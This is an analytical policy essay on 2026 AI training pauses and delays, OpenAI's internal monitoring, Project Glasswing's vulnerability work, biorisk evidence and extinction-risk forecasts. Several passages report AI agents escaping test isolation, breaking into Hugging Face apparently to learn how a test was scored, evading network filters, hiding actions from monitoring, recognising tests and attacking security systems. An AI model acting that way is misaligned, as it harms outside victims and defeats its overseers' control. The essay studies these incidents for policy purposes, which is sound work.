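Suppose a company postpones a large training run for six weeks while its other research continues, and dangerous capabilities arrive three days later as a result. If the postponement also interrupts the company's safety researchers for a week, they will have four fewer days to prepare than they would have had without it. But if the company uses the six weeks to move a hundred engineers into safety work, that could matter far more than the three-day delay.

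How much a delay improves safety also depends on the kind of work to be done. Companies already know how to cut a test environment off from the internet, and may need only a few weeks to do it properly. But a few weeks are unlikely to be enough to find a way to prove that a capable model has no hidden aims, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

On 1 December 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's forecasts of what the measures in Amodei's second essay would achieve, based on the group's own model of how AI speeds up AI research. He gives median delays for two milestones. The earlier is reached when an AI system matches the best humans at AI research and can automate all of it, and the later when AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

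| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one large training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate puts the figure slightly too low.

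A two-week wait would achieve more than a six-week delay, mainly because a waiting period applies again to each new model and directly slows the process by which AI improves AI. If a new model would let a company do research twice as fast, but the company has to wait 60 days before using it, the company does 60 days' worth of work at the old speed in that time instead of 120. It then needs another 30 days at the new speed to make up the difference, so the rule delays its research by 30 days.

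If a model multiplies the speed of research by *s*, a wait of *D* days delays research by *D* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait for a model that made research ten times as fast would delay it by 54 days. The next model brings another wait, and the delays add up. This calculation is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it suggests that the delays to the later milestone are longer because a company has to go through more waiting periods to get there.

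Anthropic's postponement happens once and lets most research continue. Staff and AI agents can keep running experiments and improving the training method, so the training run starts late but may produce a better model. In the notes to his essay, Amodei admits that smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

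Amodei still calls six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can badly weaken a company's position in the race while giving the public very little extra time. Amodei is describing how the delay affects Anthropic's position against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much later the danger arrives.

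The estimates for the 60 to 90 day period probably overstate the delay, because they rest on assumptions that Lifland himself calls generous. He assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027, the month the new Congress first meets, and that it covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The figures for the 14-day period assume that companies keep to it for as long as AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

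Lifland also says that his medians come from wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. The delays depend heavily on how much each new model speeds up research, which is still in dispute. If a model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait for it would set research back by about five days, and there would be less reason to fear runaway progress. The AI Futures Project has a stake in the result, because low estimates support its view that Amodei's measures don't go far enough.

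At face value, a delay of up to five months is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and far shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks researchers need. An agency could narrow the gap by extending the waiting period. Because the period would not apply to safety research, very little of the delay would be wasted.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's first pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached "Critical". This is a level of hacking ability that triggers the company's strictest safeguards.

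Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research, some smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued.

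OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to monitor many more of them. It had not previously monitored every training or test run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

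OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If that is correct, the company could have prevented it by applying those safeguards to its own research, without any new scientific discovery. Even a short delay can give a company time for that sort of work.

It's harder to tell whether the pause made Astra itself safer. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

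But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so much of the improvement probably began before the pause. Astra also recognises many tests as tests, and the outside testers Rodriguez describes could not tell whether it was safe.

On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got past a filter in the company's new network controls and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI had assumed this could not happen when it argued that the run was safe. The company abandoned the run, and on 25 September it announced that it had paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools.

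Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites, but OpenAI's report gives the internet access on 20 September as the reason. The second pause covered more activities than the first but was shorter. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had limited the pause to its most capable models, so work with weaker ones could presumably continue.

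During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version after OpenAI reported the flaw, so this pause also helped people outside the company.

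OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. On 22 October two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had since patched all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Their review is therefore evidence that OpenAI's systems needed work, but it doesn't show that the September pause was long enough.

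When the pause began, Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and restart as soon as possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). The attempts to break out suggest that OpenAI did more than close the one gap. But it had also tested its defences in August and missed that gap. Condon reported that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

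### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. The delay applies to the first and most expensive stage, in which the model gains its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, it did not follow a security incident or, as Lotz reported, a credible concern about one. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

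Anthropic has begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their learned parameters harder to steal. It is also gradually replacing other companies' software with its own, UA.News reports.

The most valuable change may be the transfer, still under way, of more than 100 people to safety and security work. If 100 people spent the whole six weeks on their new work, they would contribute 600 person-weeks. Postponing the danger by three days would give the same people only about 43 extra person-weeks. The transfer also takes engineers away from research that makes models more powerful, so Anthropic's measures together could delay dangerous capabilities by more than the postponed run alone.

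It is too early for an outsider to check the results. Amodei says embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. They might be able to judge in January whether the company has met its higher standard, but they would need fuller access than Mowshowitz thinks companies have given so far.

They would also need something to measure. Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 fixed security problems means little unless somebody knows how many problems remain and how serious they are. The number of staff who have changed jobs also means little without that information.

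OpenAI's 30 November proposal could help. It would base limits on AI development partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

If companies reported both figures over time, outsiders could see whether monitoring was keeping up with capability during a delay. But perplexity would not reveal every dangerous skill, and the monitoring tests would have to work on models that can detect when they are being tested.

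### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Belrose and other critics argue that delay can slow safety research by keeping researchers from stronger models. Some evidence from 2026 supports them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Developers evidently learned something about alignment in the time between the two models.

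Researchers might have learned how to make Astra behave better than Sol without building a more capable model. Astra and Sol differ in both abilities and safety training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. A better experiment would be to give Astra's safety training to a model no more capable than Sol. If that model behaved as well as Astra, researchers could make similar progress during a pause.

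OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its September exercise, in which AI agents found flaws that people had missed, shows why. But the company ran that exercise while training had stopped, using models it already had. A ban on training new models would still let researchers use existing ones for this work.

A halt that restricts existing models is more likely to hold up safety research. In August OpenAI kept many jobs involving Astra paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. This suggests that the halt had interrupted some of the research it was meant to help. A rule that left companies no computing power for research could do the same unless it exempted safety work.

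None of these delays was long enough to test Belrose's fear about a long pause. Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to learn from a model in six weeks, but they might in ten years. MIRI would reply that they could use those ten years to develop theory that does not depend on stronger models. Belrose doubts this, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience does not settle the disagreement.

AI may help with some kinds of research more than others. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed concerned well-specified tasks, where it is easy to check whether a model has succeeded. Some safety work is also well specified, such as finding a way out of a locked test environment, but judging whether a model is honest is much less so. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than less well-specified safety research, safety research falls further behind with each new model,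 and the case for a delay grows stronger. If AI helps both equally, companies could gain more safety by giving safety researchers more computing power than by waiting.

The delays of 2026 were also too short to show whether a jump in capabilities follows a halt. At the rate Belrose used for the overhang argument, chips improve by only about 3% in six weeks. OpenAI released Astra soon after its August pause, but it had been training the model before the pause began, so Astra's hacking ability is not evidence of such a jump.

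Lifland's estimate implies something like a small rebound. If putting off a run for 42 days delays dangerous capabilities by only three days, other progress makes up about 93% of the lost time. Most of that progress would come from research that continues during the delay. A stricter halt would therefore allow less catching up, but it would also disrupt safety work more unless that work were exempt.

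### What people lose by waiting

Amodei expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and OpenAI gives similar reasons for arguing that it is imperative to keep building smarter models. Rodriguez answers that during a pause the public would keep the models it already has, which people have barely begun to use. In her view, a pause would sacrifice only the extra good that newer models would have done.

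If most organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor think, they also lose little from a short delay. A delay does more harm in fields where people can use a new model at once, such as scientific research and computer security. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. Defenders outside that group had to wait for those abilities while their software stayed vulnerable.

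The longer a delay lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of human extinction to save lives overall. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that future AI would eventually prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that a delay would postpone the whole benefit by the same amount of time. A two-month delay would then lead to about 100,000 deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented. With a world population of about eight billion, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000.

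On the same assumption, a ten-year pause would lead to six million deaths that AI would have prevented, and would have to lower the risk by about one in 1,300 to save as many lives. Someone who expects AI to prevent half of all deaths would put the toll of that pause at 300 million, and would want it to lower the risk by nearly four percentage points. These figures count only people alive today, as Bostrom's calculation does, so anyone who also values future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in risk.

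The 1% and the half are invented figures, but the comparison suggests that lost benefits are a weak objection to a delay of weeks or months if the delay reduces the risk of extinction even slightly. Lost benefits are a much stronger objection to a long pause, particularly for people who think the risk is already tiny or that a pause would not reduce it.

The companies bear separate costs. OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, The Free Press Journal reported. Experts told Fortune that the computing alone for OpenAI's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI, though the Greek press reported a 5% gain. Investors may have been reacting to other news, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how many customers Anthropic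 will lose if the delay continues.

Customers who switch to another company still get the benefits of AI, so one company's lost sales are not necessarily a loss to the public. But the public does lose if customers and researchers move to a less careful developer. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that danger, but it would also postpone more of AI's benefits.

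## Whether stronger defences can replace restrictions on AI

A delay is more useful if people spend it fixing the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments could avoid most restrictions on AI if they invested enough in such fixes. Their claim has to be judged separately for each danger, because the defences against a hacker, an engineered virus and a disobedient AI system have little in common.

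### The precedent of bug-finding tools

On cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the tools programmers have long had for finding flaws in software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine treats the inputs as unknowns in an equation and works out which values would lead the program into each part of its code. In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, they call these tools "superhuman" because no person can search on the same scale. Anybody, including criminals, could download the tools, yet they became mainly defensive, and people who defend computer systems paid for most of their development.

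Defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. A company can run a fuzzer on its own code before anyone else sees the product, while an outsider often has only the finished version. Repairs also last, because once users have installed a fix, attackers who later find the flaw can't use it against them.

Language models can find flaws that the older tools miss. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. This fits the precedent well enough, since defenders can use the better tool too. But a fuzzer only finds inputs that crash the program, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into an attack. Some language models can now do much of that person's work, so the precedent covers only part of what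 they add.

### Simulated attacks

In April 2026, the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release, on the 32-step simulated attack that it later used to compare open-weight models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model had solved before April 2025.

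A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation three times. Updates like this complicate licensing, because a model that officials approved in April could have been noticeably more dangerous by May without any change of name.

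AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the tests were easier in several ways. The model started each attack with access to the network, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the networks lacked much of the defensive software that real ones often have.

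The simulations left out the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen. The results therefore show what may happen to organisations without those defences, such as many schools and hospitals, but not that the defences would fail. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations. If models still succeed against them, the case for relying on resilience will be much weaker.

The same skills are useful for repairs. AISI gave its engineers two weeks to look for faults in a test copy of its research platform, using several frontier models. They found and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. However, most schools lack the security specialists that AISI has.

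### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and soon also gave more than 40 other organisations access to its model Mythos Preview. Participants could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source security.

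The companies found flaws quickly. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Mozilla's position is close to ideal for a defender, because it writes the browser, can repair it without anyone's permission and sends updates straight to its users.

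By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 organisations supplied data and that more than 9,300 patches have been released.

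How much of this Glasswing has repaired depends on which count one uses.

| Count | Flaws | Fixes | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' survey, April to July 2026 | 129,000 verified | More than 9,300 patches released | Fewer than half of the partners in the survey said how many flaws they had patched |
| Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May | 530 | 75 | Many of the reports were only weeks old |
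| Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, 2 November | 37,966 suspected | 217 marked as fixed | Nobody had yet checked most of the suspected flaws |

The last row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells a service that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, called the result "a staggering failure". In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 suspected flaws to the ledger and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the figure of 217 as the project's whole result, but the ledger leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, warns that the ledger and the partners' survey are different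 datasets that should not be compared directly.

The ledger is still good evidence of a bottleneck, though at an earlier stage than the headline suggests. Someone must review and report a suspected flaw before a maintainer can fix it. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. The ledger was growing by more than 6,000 a month that autumn, while people were reviewing roughly 1,000 a month, so reviewers would have to work about six times as fast to stop the backlog from growing.

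Anthropic responded by sending reports straight to maintainers who volunteer for them, without a human check. This leaves the checking to people who are often unpaid. Some welcome the reports, and an engineer at the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, said they were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). When professional testers checked 97 reports of serious flaws from an early version of the service, only one was invalid, though 11 duplicated other findings. But the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of their first 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

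Both results could be accurate. The testers looked only at the most serious findings across 48 projects, while curl is a single project. Its maintainers may also disagree with an outsider about which inputs the program has to withstand, and Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Each mistaken report still takes time that defenders could spend fixing real flaws.

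### From a patch to a protected hospital

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. After a maintainer writes a patch, the flaw remains open on every computer that lacks it, and distributors still have to fit the patch into their own versions of the software. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a severe flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Linux developers published a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October two of the main distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

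Older software takes even longer to fix. IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 flaws in commonly used code libraries, and a Red Hat manager said finding them was "only half the battle". The harder part was rewriting each fix to suit the old versions that companies still run. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that organisations outside the two companies' programme have to wait for the public release.

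A regional hospital at the end of this chain may depend on scanners and record systems that only the manufacturer can update, and it cannot switch them off whenever a patch arrives. Glasswing's partners count patches when they release them, not when customers install them, so the figure of 9,300 patches does not show how many flaws have been fixed in hospitals. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw, so organisations that install it late can be in more danger for a while than they were before anyone found the flaw.

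Anthropic reported much faster patching among companies that repaired their own code. Customers of its scanning product used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Firms like these could gain real protection from a delay of two or three months. A school that waits for somebody else's patch and has nobody to install it would gain much less.

Some defences do not depend on patches, so they work even against flaws that nobody has found yet. An organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed logs and separate its most important systems from the rest. A hospital could take these steps without an AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose paying outside experts to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power companies, as technology companies already do with bug bounties. This seems to be the most promising part of their programme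 for the next year or two, because it helps the organisations that Glasswing reaches last.

VulnCheck is more reassured by what attackers have done so far. It identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws discovered by Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Todd reports a similar figure for AI-discovered flaws in general, 14 of 1,061, about the usual rate for flaws of any kind. A security executive told him that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from, and ignore most of the rest.

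This is fair evidence that not every discovery is an emergency, but weaker evidence about what happens when everyone has such a model. Defenders found these flaws and kept most of them secret until a fix was ready, while AI companies limited who could use their strongest hacking models. A low rate of attacks may therefore be partly due to these limits on access.

### Early access is a restriction too

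Glasswing, often cited as an example of resilience, worked by keeping Anthropic's model Mythos Preview from everyone except the users the company chose. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the project, thought this was justified and accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient.

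The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic had asked people to trust figures it would not explain. If he is right about the model, withholding it gained defenders very little, because attackers could have used another one. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulations, which is some evidence against him, but the simulations tested whole attacks, not the search for flaws he was discussing.

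Even by Anthropic's estimate, the head start is short. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Open-weight models may follow within months. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, including power, water and health care providers, may have had only half a year's advantage.

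In October Anthropic replaced its single list of approved organisations with three levels of access. According to Todd, regional hospitals and municipal utilities can apply for the first, which covers defensive work. The second also allows authorised test attacks. The third is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each applicant. In Anthropic's tests on simulated attacks, safeguards stopped the public version at the first request in every trial and the defensive version in 46 of 50 trials. They did not block the version for authorised testers, which completed 34 of 50.

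Giving users different levels of access is close to licensing them, and it answers one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the licensing of models. A hospital's security team gets more help than a stranger, and the developer does not have to guess from a single request who is asking. But this works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can enforce levels of access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

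It also helps strong organisations more than weak ones. A small water company may qualify for access and still have no one who can use it. Anthropic intends its free scanning service for open-source teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since other teams would get more reports than they could handle, but it means the teams furthest behind benefit least.

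### Biological attack

To carry out an attack with a disease, someone who has instructions still has to obtain biological material, get access to specialised equipment and master techniques that people usually learn by practising beside someone who knows them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can intervene at these later steps now, whatever AI models can explain. Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, they suggest tracking dangerous materials, using AI to assess new compounds, and asking trusted experts to test whether AI would help them get past the controls.

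DNA screening is attractive because relatively few companies make genetic material to order. But the policy the United States adopted in late 2026 does not bind foreign suppliers, and voluntary checks leave gaps because some laboratories stay outside the industry's screening group. Screening also works less well on sequences that resemble no known pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise restrictions on AI for relying on a single chokepoint, and relying on DNA screening alone would be the same mistake.

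The best direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to do laboratory work, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

If the groups were about equal in size, that was four people against five. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate, to about 13%, or cutting it almost to zero. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it does not rule out a large benefit.

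The low success rate in both groups is more informative than the difference between them. About 94% of the novices failed, although all of them could look up instructions, so lack of practical skill seems to be a real obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. It is less of an obstacle for attackers who already have training, such as a state programme or a group that recruits a biologist. They might need only the specialised advice that a novice could not use.

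The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict Hong and co-authors, who studied novices and older models. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and showing how much the danger has grown would take another laboratory trial, with current models and some trained participants.

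Failures of defence are harder to reverse in biology than in computer security. A company can restore its files from a backup, but deaths are permanent, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. People who trust early warning and vaccines to contain an outbreak can accept more capable models with fewer safeguards, while those who doubt them have a reason to want safeguards in the models as well as screening at the laboratories, since the two fail for different reasons. A filter on a model may stop an attacker who has found a careless supplier, and screening may stop one who has downloaded an open-weight model.

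### The Hugging Face break-in

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that defences outside a model protect against misalignment, because good security makes a hospital harder to break into whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI system acting on its own. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first large test of this claim.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it believed were isolated. According to METR, which investigated in August, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

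The attack on Hugging Face offers a good deal of support to people who favour resilience. If OpenAI is right that its existing safeguards for customers would have been enough, ordinary engineering would have helped. The agents' aims did not make them immune to better security and closer monitoring. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified the attackers, so a victim could respond without knowing whether a person or a machine was behind it, and the damage did not last.

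People who favour restrictions point out that many defences failed at once. The agents got into at least two technology companies, which presumably defend themselves better than a school does. The developer knew more about the agents than anyone, yet took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own part in it. In September, after OpenAI had rebuilt its controls, another agent reached the internet. Supporters of restrictions ask what would happen with a more capable system that had a reason to stay hidden, if agents behave this way while trying to do well in a test.

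The claim about outside defences is only partly right. Patching a flaw stops an AI agent from exploiting it, just as it stops a criminal, but police cannot deter an agent with the threat of prison. Glasswing gave defenders time by keeping a model from attackers, and they get no such head start when the attacker is a model that its developer is still testing. Hospitals cannot use a model to prepare if it exists only inside OpenAI, and the company may be running it without the safeguards it adds for customers.

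The barrier around the developer's own computers is therefore the most useful one. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept rules that require it, though they probably could not accept a general power to stop training when a company cannot show that the barrier works.

The break-in is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The agents pursued a narrow goal and left enough traces for investigators to reconstruct their actions. The AI Futures Project expects a much more capable system to defeat monitoring, and an incident with today's agents can't confirm or refute that.

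### Who has paid for resilience

Private companies have funded many of the new defences, largely by giving away use of their own products. For Glasswing, Anthropic promised free use of its model worth 25 times as much as its promised donations to open-source security groups. The partners can also use the model to write patches, but the backlog suggests that open-source projects needed people more than they needed another source of reports.

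American public funding for cyber defence has been modest. The infrastructure law of 2021 set aside $1 billion over four years to improve cybersecurity in state and local government. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission offered schools and libraries $200 million over three years, but applicants asked for $3.7 billion, so many schools that knew they needed help could not get it. Both programmes predate the AI models that now cause concern. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked for a federal response to AI's effect on hacking in 2026, they could cite only a letter in which members of Congress asked agencies to coordinate better.

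DNA screening went further than most other measures, perhaps because it costs the government little. A few firms do the checking, while protecting hospitals requires money and staff for thousands of institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that restrictions on AI are appealing because they burden only a handful of companies and the president can partly impose them alone. They blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures for the federal government's poor record on work that needs wider cooperation.

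They treat that as a fault in execution, which the government should fix. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a strategy that depends on good government has to be judged by the government that will carry it out. That is fair, but it also applies to their own proposals. Koonin and Belrose doubt a global pause largely because they expect states to refuse to sign or to cheat, so supporters who consider resilience politically unrealistic can't simply assume that a treaty with China is achievable.

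Defences can help even when they are incomplete, though. If Congress pays to protect half the country's hospitals, those hospitals are safer whatever happens to the rest. A partial pause may be worth much less, and Belrose thinks it could make matters worse by moving the work to less careful developers. This is a good reason to fund resilience even in a badly run country. The argument is weaker for epidemics, which can start where defences are weakest and spread to places that prepared well.

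The case for a short restriction alone is also weaker if defences go unfunded. Amodei's waiting period would give a company up to 90 days to improve its safeguards, but it would not help a hospital that couldn't afford to hire anyone in that time. The same law could also pay for the hospital's repairs, but Congress would have to pass both parts and provide new money for the repairs every year.

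## Whether disputed probabilities can justify restrictions

Congress needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is to decide how much to spend on defences or how far to restrict AI companies. A 10% chance of human extinction this century would justify very expensive precautions, while a one-in-a-million chance would justify few beyond those that are useful for other reasons. Serious forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, and some critics of restrictions think governments should not rely on any of them.

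### Where the estimates come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine them predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without evidence, and they think people should be just as skeptical of estimates of extinction by AI. A forecaster could defend an estimate with records of similar events, a reliable model or a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can support an estimate for AI.

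Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Deciding which drivers count as similar always takes judgment, but different choices might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line of deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

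Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when human-level systems will arrive, on the assumption that they need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control such systems.

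Without records or a model, forecasters have to use their own judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate exercise of this kind in 2022, a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and proven skill in prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
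|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A track record cannot show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other does the same, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Her mistake affects about one forecast in 100 and barely changes her score. They calculate that reliably identifying her as the worse forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A person can therefore have an excellent record on elections and still vastly overestimate the risk of extinction.

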